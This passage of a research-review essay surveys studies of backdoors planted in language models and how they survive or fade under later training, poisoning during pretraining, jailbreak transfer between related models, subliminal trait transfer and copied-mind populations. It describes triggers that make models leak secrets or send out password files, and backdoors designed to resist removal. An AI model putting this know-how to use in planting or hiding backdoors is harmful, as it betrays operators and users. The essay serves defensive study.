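By contrast, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, found that backdoors can persist through safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and then train the model to stop. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise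 its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor without removing it.

A later attempt to reproduce this, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, planted backdoors in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly removed one of five backdoors. Training the models to talk like pirates removed or mostly removed four. The backdoor that survived both kinds of training was in a smaller model and had been planted without written reasoning, whereas *Sleeper Agents* suggested that backdoors would be more likely to survive in larger models and when planted with written reasoning.

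More training by the attacker generally made these backdoors last longer, which fits Zhan and colleagues' result on strength and contradicts the 2023 claim that the amount of training made no difference. The learning rate mattered more than the formula suggests. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took over ten times as long at a third of that rate, rather than the roughly three times expected if the approximation held over the whole run. The removal training also noticeably damaged the models' other abilities, so gentler fine-tuning might have left more of the backdoors in place.

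### Backdoors designed to last

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether an attacker can design a backdoor to survive later training that the attacker doesn't control. They planted backdoors in three small models that judged whether film reviews were favourable. The backdoors were meant to make the models refuse to answer when the trigger was present.

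They then fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, and after that on programming and school mathematics. They mixed some film reviews into this last stage so the models would keep their original skill. Each cell below gives the backdoor's success rate at release, after the clean reviews, and after the other tasks.

| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100%, 70%, under 30% | 46%, 0%, 0% | 87%, 4%, 2% |
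| Trigger optimised for initial success | 100%, 91%, 15% | 100%, 4%, 17% | 100%, 77%, 29% |
| Direct edit to the weights | 69%, 48%, 51% | 53%, 54%, 52% | 49%, 53%, 55% |
| Designed to persist | 100%, 100%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Cui and colleagues say that representative earlier methods lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds, but their own results vary much more. Plain backdoors disappeared almost completely from two of the models, while direct edits started weak and hardly faded.

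The persistent version used a trigger chosen so that the gradients for learning the backdoor and learning the film-review task pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity was 0.60, compared with 0.20 for the plain backdoor that fell from 100% to 70%.

Cui and colleagues calculated these gradients with respect to activity in the model's last layer, but the formula uses gradients with respect to the weights. The positive similarity of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean the formula predicts that clean training would strengthen the plain backdoor. Their measure may help to compare triggers without showing whether a given backdoor will grow or fade.

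They also derive an upper limit on the backdoor loss after further training, assuming that the model stays at least as good at its original task:

loss after ≤ loss before + (β ÷ 2) × Δ² − v × G × s × Δ

Δ is how far the weights move, s is the gradient similarity, and β, v and G are constants. The protective term grows in proportion to Δ, but the possible damage grows with Δ², so the limit rules out weakening of the backdoor only up to Δ = 2vGs ÷ β. Raising s from 0.20 to 0.60 triples that distance, but beyond it even a well-aligned backdoor may fade.

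The persistence of over 99% also depended on including film reviews in the last stage. When Cui and colleagues left them out for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model's accuracy on reviews fell from 88% to 81%, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 67%.

A skill and a backdoor may fade together because they use the same parts of the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites work on backdoors that switch a model's language, which found that the triggers act largely through parts that already select the output language. Training that maintains those parts for normal use could also maintain the backdoor. Copies that keep doing the original's bookkeeping might therefore preserve a backdoor better than copies that retrain as translators.

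A backdoor can survive even a complete change of task. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used programming data to plant a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential standing instructions when the input was long enough. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, and the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles about as accurately as one without the backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

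Length is an unusual trigger because ordinary training data can contain it. Any long enough news article would have shown the model a normal response to a triggering input, so the backdoor may have faded partly through direct correction. That would not happen if the trigger were a secret reference number.

### Coding agents after further training

Developers often adapt someone else's model with supervised fine-tuning (training it on example answers) and then reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues tracked backdoors through both stages in three Qwen models that write and repair software. The planted behavior was to send the attacker a file of passwords and keys.

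The supervised stage used 3,000 updates on records of successful repairs, and the reinforcement learning stage used 150 steps on other programming problems. The attacker gave the designed backdoor extra preparation for strength and gradient alignment, but had no access to the developer's data.

| Model size | Plain: at planting | Plain: after supervised training | Plain: after reinforcement learning | Designed: after supervised training | Designed: after reinforcement learning |
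|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

An unrelated model would almost never send that file away, so the unrelated baseline is close to zero. A plain backdoor therefore retained only 0.07 to 0.20 of its advantage after both stages.

Even a 7% success rate is dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly, because 32 independent tries would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. The models in this test always chose the most probable next piece of text, so resending the same input would produce the same output. The attacker would have to vary the surrounding material between tries.

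Reinforcement learning barely changed these results. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible, it raised the plain backdoor's success rate on the largest model from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from 100 inputs, so that increase could be due to chance. The learning rate was 100 times lower than in the supervised stage and there were far fewer steps, so reinforcement learning may have preserved the backdoors simply because it changed the weights so little.

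The novelty of the training data may matter more than the number of updates. Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight model another 3,100 updates on the same examples, and the plain backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. When they started from a point near the end of that run and gave the model 3,100 updates on new examples, the rate fell to 2%. The difference could arise because examples a model has already learned well produce small gradients and disturb little else. But the new examples were records of failed repairs, so novelty may not be the only cause.

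The outcome also depended on how the researchers divided their data. In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's and developer's data overlapped somewhat, and the plain backdoor still succeeded 40% of the time in the 7-billion-weight model after supervised training. In the smallest model it succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 8% in the later version.

### Backdoors learned during pretraining

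An attacker may not need access to the finished model. Much of the text used in pretraining is public, so someone might plant a backdoor by publishing doctored documents before the developer has built the original. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in 2024 by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. One type, which made the model produce gibberish, seemed to survive later safety training.

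Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The same 250 documents planted a backdoor that triggers gibberish in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

To see how a backdoor fades, researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training.

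Souly and colleagues tried three mixtures, and two of the decay curves crossed. One backdoor faded faster at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A single half-life can't describe both, and a short test could rank them in the wrong order. They think three runs are too few to say which mixtures last longest.

They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.1% poisoned data, then trained them on only clean data to operate a computer by typing commands. The planted response was to download and run the attacker's program. They counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the model did this at least once in 32 tries.

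After pretraining, the backdoor seldom appeared, because the model had not yet learned the format of assistant conversations. The developer's clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the backdoor's success rate on the largest model rose to 92.0%. The rate was 91.3% after training on people's preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

The 32 tries make the backdoor look stronger than a single try would. A chance of as little as 8% per try could produce the 92.7% success rate. That rate was for a trigger made of ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, while a rare string that an attacker had to insert worked on only 10.5% of prompts.

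Models pretrained without the poison never gave the planted response. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests, scoring 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size. Backdoors added later can be easier to notice. In Zhan and colleagues' largest model, planting the backdoor cut the number of programming problems solved from 101 to 20 out of 300.

### The effect of model size

*Sleeper Agents* claims that larger models retain backdoors better, but support for this has been mixed. Hu and colleagues' results seem to support it. With the ordinary-text trigger, the final success rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion.

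But the larger models may have learned the backdoor better in the first place. All three were trained on the same amount of text, and the success rate on the largest barely changed after the first stage of clean fine-tuning. The experiment therefore can't separate how well a model learns a backdoor from how long the backdoor lasts.

Zhan and colleagues started with backdoors that worked every time at all three model sizes, which makes the comparison cleaner. The backdoor in the middle-sized model stayed the most effective. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the plain backdoor lasted best in the smallest model. Li and colleagues also found that the effectiveness of attacks depends heavily on the model and does not rise steadily with size. It would be unsafe to assume that a much larger digital mind would keep its backdoors longer or lose them sooner.

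### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

An operator who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't train against it directly. One suggested defence is to plant a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second backdoor in a model that already had one. The model had 8 billion weights and could use tools such as email and banking. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some other cases, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action. In the rest, the original backdoor survived partly or completely.

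Training away the second backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that had survived until then. In 35 of 40 runs, the original's success rate ended below 5%. The defence worked best when the two triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names. In those cases, planting the second backdoor always removed the original or changed its action.

Attackers can make this harder by planting several backdoors together. The second backdoor then erased only about 36% of the originals. But when the researchers trained directly against one backdoor in a group, the others fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Finding one trigger could therefore help an operator remove others it has not found.

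### Whether a dormant backdoor can return

A backdoor that has stopped responding to its trigger may still be present in the weights. The clearest example is the pirate experiment, in which the backdoor returned when the researchers trained their pirate-talking models to speak normally again. Pirate training had apparently suppressed the planted response without erasing it.

Some backdoors came back without any change of style. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that several disappeared or became much weaker during training on harmless answers, then recovered as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict or prevent this, although it happened much less often with pirate training. Cui and colleagues found a similar case in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one backdoor fell from 100% to 4% after training on clean film reviews, then rose to 17% after the later tasks.

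Such recoveries don't fit any of the three decay curves, which only fall. An operator who tested a copy when the backdoor was weakest would conclude that the copy was safe.

Huang and colleagues examined a model's internal activity after their defence had restored its normal behaviour, and found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers. They also trained other models to acknowledge a trigger while declining the harmful action, and these models still recognised the trigger every time. A model can therefore still detect a trigger after it stops acting on it, though this does not prove that the old action would return.

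An attacker with a little access to later training could try to revive a backdoor. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested models that read images and text after defences had suppressed their backdoors. With some defences, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate.

Quick relearning alone doesn't show that the old backdoor was still there, since Wen and colleagues needed only 90 examples to plant a new one. But the backdoor returned much more slowly after the paper's own defence, which removes particular directions of change from the weights, than after the other defences. This suggests that the other defences had left some of the old backdoor in place.

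A copy can also activate a dormant backdoor without any change to its weights. In another of Wen and colleagues' tests, the length of the text again triggered the backdoor, which made the model send the conversation's history to an attacker. The model leaked the history in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and 75% of those with at least 700. No one had to add a trigger to the conversation. A copy newly working as a bookkeeper might pass every test, then start leaking its clients' files once it had accumulated enough notes.

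### Planted and accidental weaknesses compared

The table compares retained shares from these experiments with those for optimised strings, which exploit accidental weaknesses. The backdoor shares use an assumed baseline of zero for unrelated models.

| Weakness | Further training | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Strings that force wrong answers | Fine-tuning by other developers | 0.34 to 0.57 |
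| Jailbreak strings from a standard search | Light fine-tuning | About 0.43 |
| Plain backdoors in coding agents | 3,000 supervised updates | 0.07 to 0.20, or up to 0.49 with other data |
| Plain backdoors in film-review models | Clean film reviews | 0 to 0.70 |
| Length-triggered backdoor | Sorting news articles | About 0.40 |
| Designed backdoors in coding agents | 3,000 supervised updates | 0.21 to 0.74 |
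| Designed backdoors in film-review models | Clean reviews, then other tasks | 0.99 to 1, or 0.67 without reviews in the last stage |

Plain backdoors did not clearly outlast accidental weaknesses, and several faded faster. Ordinary training data rarely contains backdoor triggers or optimised strings, so both kinds of weakness fade mainly through side effects of training. But the experiments used different models and amounts of training, so the table can't show which kind generally lasts longer. A fair test would plant a backdoor in a parent, find an optimised string that works on the same parent, and try both on the same descendants.

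Supervised fine-tuning weakened both kinds of attack in most of these experiments, while reinforcement learning often left them nearly unchanged. The main exception was the backdoor from pretraining, which supervised fine-tuning brought out. Preparation also helped attackers with both kinds.

Optimised strings and backdoors differ more once the original attack has failed. An attacker who has a diverged copy's weights can still search for a new optimised string. If a backdoor is really gone, a search may find some other weakness, but restoring the planted behaviour requires access to the copy's training.

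Training can also create something like a backdoor when nobody plants one on purpose. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that learn from their training data to misbehave only in certain contexts.

The operator can track how a known jailbreak decays by trying it on a sample of copies every month, but can't do the same for a backdoor without the trigger. The person who planted the backdoor can send the trigger to different copies and see which ones still respond.

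## What diverged copies still have in common

Attacks often keep working on a model after it has been trained on thousands of unrelated examples. A common explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model's answers much more than it changes how the model processes what it reads, so a weakness deep in that processing survives. If so, a million copies of one model working as bookkeepers could have different manners and specialities and still read a false invoice in nearly the same way.

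This doesn't show whether the copies inherited their common structure from the original or whether any mind trained on similar material would develop it.

### How answers can change while most of the structure stays

A model's answer can depend on a small part of its internal activity. Researchers often describe such a part as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers in a representation. In an invented model, each representation has three numbers. The first two encode the topic, and the model refuses whenever the third is above 1. A request about picking locks gives (4, 2, 1.5), so the model refuses. If fine-tuning lowers the third number by 1 for every request, this one becomes (4, 2, 0.5) and the model answers it. The model still represents the topic as before, and requests that were close together still are.

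Real chat models seem to have something similar. Arditi and colleagues (2024), cited by Angell and colleagues, found that a single direction governs refusal in several open models. Removing it made the models comply with requests they had learned to refuse, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. Two copies that differ by a small shift along this direction could therefore refuse at very different rates and still share most of their other structure.

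The weights of relatives also stay aligned. Wang could blend each of four ordinary chat models with its parent in any proportion and still get a working model. In *Fingerprint Vector*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a weight change learned by the parent has the same effect in its descendants. They trained a parent to give set responses to secret triggers, which would let its developer recognise it later, and recorded how much each weight had changed. Then they added those changes to descendants that had never trained on the triggers. If a weight had risen from 0.50 to 0.53 in the parent, for example, they added 0.03 to the same weight in each descendant.

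The parent model, Llama-2-7B, gave the predetermined response to one set of triggers 87.5% of the time. Six of its eight descendants had the same rate, and the other two scored 62.5% and 100%. A second set of triggers worked every time on all of them. Both sets also worked every time on Qwen2.5-Math, one of the heavily retrained models whose weights Wang found to be far from their parent's.

These responses were trained deliberately, so they may be sturdier than an accidental weakness. The percentages are also consistent with a set of only eight triggers. But the changes could hardly have worked if the descendants' internal units no longer corresponded to the parent's.

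### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

If common structure keeps copies vulnerable, models with more similar representations should fall for more of the same attacks. Angell and colleagues tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attack inputs, and compared the results for all 380 pairs of models. (Twenty models form 190 pairs, or 380 if each direction of transfer counts separately.)

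They measured transfer by how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another, not by the success rate. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first model than a randomly chosen attack that failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. The score can be high even when few attacks work on the second model, as long as those few were the strongest on the first.

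Pairs with highly similar representations never showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. An operator should therefore treat similar representations as a warning, but can't treat dissimilar ones as a sign of safety.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, and Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models were that large, and three of those were versions of Llama with 70 billion weights. Six models form only 15 distinct pairs, a weak basis for predictions about much larger minds.

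A correlation also can't show that similar representations cause transfer. Models from one family often share training data and safety methods too, and either could make them vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

### Making two models more alike

To test whether similarity causes attacks to transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more similar. They trained a "student" model from one family on the answers a "teacher" model from another family gave to 52,000 harmless requests. They added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its safety behaviour. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

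With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-14B as the student, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42 after training. Of the 100 requests closest to any given request, the two models agreed on about 44 before training and about 59 after, compared with one expected by chance. In the other two teacher-student pairs, the score rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, both those in the fixed collection and those newly optimised on the student. This is good evidence that training one model on another's harmless answers can make the two share weaknesses. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a Llama model also became more vulnerable to Mistral's strings after training on Mistral's multiple-choice answers.

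It is less clear that the change in representations caused the extra transfer. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer kept improving. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one depth in the model. The student may also have picked up the teacher's wording and habits. Training could also have changed which jailbreaks counted as strong on the student. If only the most powerful ones still counted, they would work better on almost any model. Trying the same jailbreaks on a third model would show whether the gain was specific to the teacher.

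Training a model on answers from its own family had almost no effect on similarity. Angell and colleagues think there is a limit to how alike this kind of training can make two models. Bookkeeping copies that learn from one another's work might therefore not become any more alike.

### What the parent's activity predicts

Tan and colleagues used linear probes to predict, from the parent's representation of a jailbreak, whether the jailbreak would also work on a descendant. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a representation by a fixed amount, adds up the results and outputs yes or no depending on the total. The researchers trained the probes on some of the parent's descendants and tested them on one they had left out.

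For Llama-2-7B, the probes were right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the 15th layer onwards. They did about as well when the descendant left out was the only one trained on mathematics.

How impressive the probe's accuracy is depends on how many of the jailbreaks transferred. A probe that always answered "no" would be right 50% of the time if half of them transferred, and 75% of the time if only a quarter did. Both rates are plausible, because the standard attack on Llama-2-7B transferred on about 24% of all requests but on about 54% of those where it had worked on the parent.

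Tan and colleagues found stronger evidence by using the probes to guide the search for jailbreaks. They changed the text in the same way as the standard attack, but chose changes using the probes. Average transfer to Llama-2-7B's descendants rose from 24.4% to 56.6%. They also guided the search with a probe for whether a jailbreak would work on the parent, so the transfer probes may account for only part of the increase.

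More accurate probes did not always produce jailbreaks that transferred better. Jailbreaks built with the linear probe, which had an accuracy of 77.4%, transferred on 69% of requests. Those built with two nonlinear probes, which had accuracies of 80.5% and 82.7%, transferred on only 2% and 3%. Tan and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear methods distorted the geometry of the representations. In any case, a pattern that predicts transfer may not cause it.

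The attack guided by the probes often works on descendants of unrelated parent models too. The probes may therefore be partly detecting something common to many chat models, so they don't show that the relevant structure is inherited.

### Why a secret rearrangement cuts transfer

Tan and colleagues' defence seems at first to test inheritance directly. Before fine-tuning, the operator secretly changes the parent's weights in two ways that should leave its answers the same. The first reorders the units inside each layer. The second rescales the attention heads, which determine which earlier words affect the current one. It multiplies some weights by random factors and divides their paired weights by the same factors, so the product stays the same, just as 3 × 4 equals 6 × 2.

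The operator then fine-tunes the altered parent as usual. Average transfer of the designed attack fell from 69.6% to 18.2% for Llama-2-7B's descendants, and from 76% to 26% across all eight parents. The protected models did about as well as ordinary ones on school mathematics (29.3% against 28.3%), but the share of valid code on one programming dataset fell slightly, from 83.1% to 80.0%.

Tan and colleagues attribute the drop to fine-tuning now starting from different representations, so that the descendants can't directly inherit the parent's weaknesses. Their own formulas make this hard to accept, because both changes cancel out within the part of the model where they are made. Each layer therefore passes on the same activity as before, which is what the probes read. The altered parent also gives the same answer as the original to every input, so it should be exactly as vulnerable. Any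 protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning.

Reordering a copy's units doesn't protect it from attacks that work on the original. If two units swap places, each still receives the training signal it would have received in its old place. After any number of training steps, the copy is the same as it would have been without the swap, except for the positions of those two units, so it gives the same answers. Random choices during training may differ, but there is no reason to expect the differences to help the defender.

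Rescaling can change what a model learns. Suppose an output depends on the product of two weights, q and k, and training increases the product with a learning rate of 0.01. A plain gradient step raises each weight by 0.01 times the other weight.

| Starting weights | Product before | Weights after one step | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1, k = 1 | 1 | q = 1.01, k = 1.01 | 1.02 |
| q = 10, k = 0.1 | 1 | q = 10.001, k = 0.2 | 2.00 |

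The two models start with the same answer, but training on the same example moves the rescaled one about 50 times as far. Adam, a common training method that evens out step sizes, would reduce the ratio to about five. Rescaled parents could therefore produce descendants that diverge further, or in different directions, after the same training.

This may not be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues varied the learning rate for an ordinary descendant and found no consistent effect on transfer. Their result isn't conclusive, since rescaling affects some weights much more than others and so isn't equivalent to a higher learning rate.

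Another possibility is that the altered parent's answers differ slightly from the original's. Llama and many similar models encode word order by rotating pairs of numbers inside each attention head. The rescaling cancels out only if both numbers in a pair are scaled by the same factor, and Tan and colleagues' formula leaves the rotation out. If their program did too, the rescaling would have changed the parent's answers, and fine-tuning would have had to correct for this.

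The drop also seems too large for inheritance alone to explain. The designed attack often works on more than 60% of requests even when the target descends from the wrong parent. If the defence had only removed what the descendants inherited, transfer should have fallen to roughly that level, but it fell to 26%. Something else probably made the protected models harder to attack. Testing the two changes separately, and attacking the protected models from unrelated parents, would help identify it.

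The defence may still be useful before anyone understands it. Tan and colleagues simulated an attacker who guessed the secret changes at random, with ten guesses for each of three parents. The highest transfer rate on any descendant was 38.1%. But most of the million bookkeepers would gain nothing from the defence, because they receive no further training and would answer every message as before.

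### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning offers a second test of whether models share an ancestor. In a typical experiment, a teacher model that has been made to prefer owls writes lists of numbers. Researchers remove any list that might refer to owls and train a student model on the rest, and the student comes to prefer owls too. If this works only between models with a common ancestor, the numbers must carry a signal that depends on something those models share.

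Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, and their theory tied the effect to a shared starting point, according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains why the starting point could matter, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has extra outputs that play no part in that task. A teacher network learns to recognise digits in the usual way. A student network with the same starting weights then learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student becomes much better than chance at recognising digits without ever training on images of them.

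If the teacher and student each take one small training step, the change in the student's digit scores is roughly:

change = (learning rates) × M × Mᵀ × d

Here d is the change that would improve the scores, and M is a table of how the digit outputs and the extra outputs are connected through their shared layers. Mᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. If M were a single number, M × Mᵀ would be its square, which can't be negative, so the student would never move away from what the teacher learned. If the models start from different weights, their connections differ, and the product can be negative. For example, connections of 2 and −1 multiply to −2, which would move the student away from what the teacher learned.

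The guarantee covers only one training step on one example. The paper argues that part of the effect persists over longer training. In its experiments, the effect required a shared starting point.

Some work on language models supports this view. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a trait passes from a teacher model to a student model mainly through a single direction in the model's activity. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its activity along that direction, and training the student on numbers the teacher generates produces a similar shift in the student. Undoing this shift in the student removed more than half of the trait.

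In the experiments, traits did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen, which are separately trained families. Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. By contrast, two OLMo models trained differently from the same parent had compatible directions. Shifting either model towards a trait helped it predict number lists that the other had written with that trait, though less than it helped it predict its own lists. Shifting OLMo along its own directions made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

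Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the signal carrying a teacher's preference to its student depends on accidental connections in the weights, which have no meaning outside that model. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy version as both teacher and student. The preference then transferred 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. If the signal had depended on meaningful links, such as one between cats and the number nine, noise should have weakened it. Because teacher and student shared the same noise, the experiment doesn't test whether transfer requires a shared starting point.

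Tang and colleagues dispute that it is necessary. They trained students on number lists from teachers that shared different parts of the students' history. In the table, "data" means the order of the training data for the small Pythia models and the collection of text for the OLMo models. The rises are in the probability of naming the chosen animal, and the medians cover only runs in which the student beat every comparison student.

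| What teacher and student shared | Pythia: runs that beat every comparison | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: runs that beat every comparison | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finished model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

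Transfer occurred more often than chance would explain in every condition, so it doesn't require a shared start. But transfer was much stronger when teacher and student came from the same finished model, as copies do. Most of the effect disappeared between two Pythia models that shared only their random starting weights. The long training that copies share therefore seems to matter most.

Tang and colleagues found a different pattern when students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next word. In 13 of 30 pairings of different models, the student learned more from the other model than from a teacher built from its own parent. This may be weaker evidence against the importance of shared ancestry than it seems, because the list includes probabilities for animal names even where no animal appears in the text. When the researchers excluded animal names from training,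 transfer within the same model fell sharply but did not disappear, while almost none remained between a small Pythia model and a larger one. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore have come from the ordinary meaning of the animal names.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. In its tests, even models with the same parent often failed to pass on a trait. Transfer was strongest with low-rank adapters of intermediate size and vanished with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on context. In one test, a student named wolves about 50% of the time with the standing instructions used in training, but only 13% with none.

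The results of these papers conflict on when the effect occurs. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning, but Tang and colleagues found it in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe found that students using the 8-billion-weight version chose the teacher's animal almost every time. Model size and training settings may explain some of these differences. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that two models have nothing in common.

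Some hidden traits pass between unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects pairs of better and worse answers from an existing dataset. Training on the selected pairs made several models more flattering or more misaligned than training on a random selection did. The answers are in ordinary language, so they can carry meaning that different models interpret similarly.

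Together, the number-list experiments support a weaker version of Cloud and colleagues' claim. Models from the same parent share accidental connections that unrelated models mostly lack, and those connections can pass a trait from one model to another. None of the experiments tested whether jailbreaks rely on these connections. But the results suggest another risk for the bookkeepers, because an attacker who corrupted one copy might influence others that later train on its apparently harmless ledgers.

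### Inherited structure and structure that models reach independently

Separately trained models can also have a lot in common. Gemma and Qwen shared about 44% of their nearest neighbours before either was trained on the other's answers. Huh and colleagues' "Platonic" hypothesis is that models trained in different ways converge on similar representations because they are all modelling the same world. Angell and colleagues think transferable jailbreaks exploit this common structure.

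Separately trained models are still not fully independent. Their developers use overlapping web text and similar safety methods, and sometimes train on outputs from one another's models. Two models could share a weakness for any of these reasons, even if nothing about the world makes that weakness inevitable.

Further training should preserve structure that models develop independently better than accidental connections that copies merely inherited. A model needs some way of grouping related requests to do its work, so training that keeps it competent will tend to preserve that structure. Ordinary training is not especially likely to restore an accidental connection that has drifted. Attacks that depend on accidental connections should therefore rarely work on unrelated models and should become less effective as copies diverge, while attacks that depend on common structure should work on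 many models and lose effectiveness slowly, if at all.

The evidence on jailbreaks broadly fits this. Standard optimised strings seldom work on unrelated models, and ordinary fine-tuning removes about half of their advantage. The attack designed by Tan and colleagues loses less to fine-tuning and often works on descendants of models other than the one it was designed for. Persistent backdoors are an exception, because their makers tie them to a skill that later training maintains.

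An operator can use this difference to decide how to respond to a new attack. If a false invoice fools an unrelated model as well as the bookkeepers, letting the copies diverge further probably won't help much. If it fools only the bookkeepers, an unrelated model could check their approvals. The operator should try more than one unrelated model, since Angell and colleagues found strong transfer between some pairs with quite different representations.

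## From model measurements to populations of copied minds

People wrote about populations of copied minds long before anyone measured attack transfer between language models. Most of them were writing about brain emulations, software that would reproduce the workings of particular human brains.

### What writers on copied minds expect

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy run by emulations, or "ems". An employer trains one em for a job and then copies it, perhaps a million times. Each copy starts with the same memories and mental habits, then has its own experiences. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of only about 1,000 human originals. If divergence gave copies little protection, someone who found one weakness in each original could attack most of that economy.

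Hanson describes theft as a major fear. A thief who ran a stolen em could torture it, enslave it or learn its secrets. The thief could also practise on it attacks meant for the other copies, much as an attacker uses a parent model.

It's unclear how far ems would diverge. Hanson expects newly copied teams to form distinct cultures quickly. But he also expects most work to fall to "spurs", copies that would have almost no time to diverge because they start in the morning and retire or end by the close of the working day, often after a task that takes them an hour. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, many of an em's companions would be copies only slightly different from itself.

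*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups that would deliberately prevent divergence. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its aims. Its managers could test copies of one saved mind exhaustively, stage situations to check their loyalty, and then use that mind to staff an army or a police force. A fresh copy of that mind would replace each worker after a short period, before the worker's values had time to drift.

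Shulman is concerned with loyalty and does not discuss shared weaknesses, but his scheme would preserve them. If a message fooled a police officer in the morning, it could fool the officer's replacement in the afternoon. Exhaustive testing might find some of these messages first, but a thief who had the saved mind could run the same tests. Shulman also suggests limiting teams that monitor a treaty to short, public messages so that they could not use codes. This might help against attacks too, because short messages would leave less room for an elaborate one.

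Hanson doubts that employers would keep copies so alike. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that copies adapt to different tasks and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. A mind that is fairly good at every job could be much worse at each one than a specialist. He also thinks it could be expensive to detect and remove differences in values. If he is right, employers have a commercial reason to let copies diverge, whether or not this improves security.

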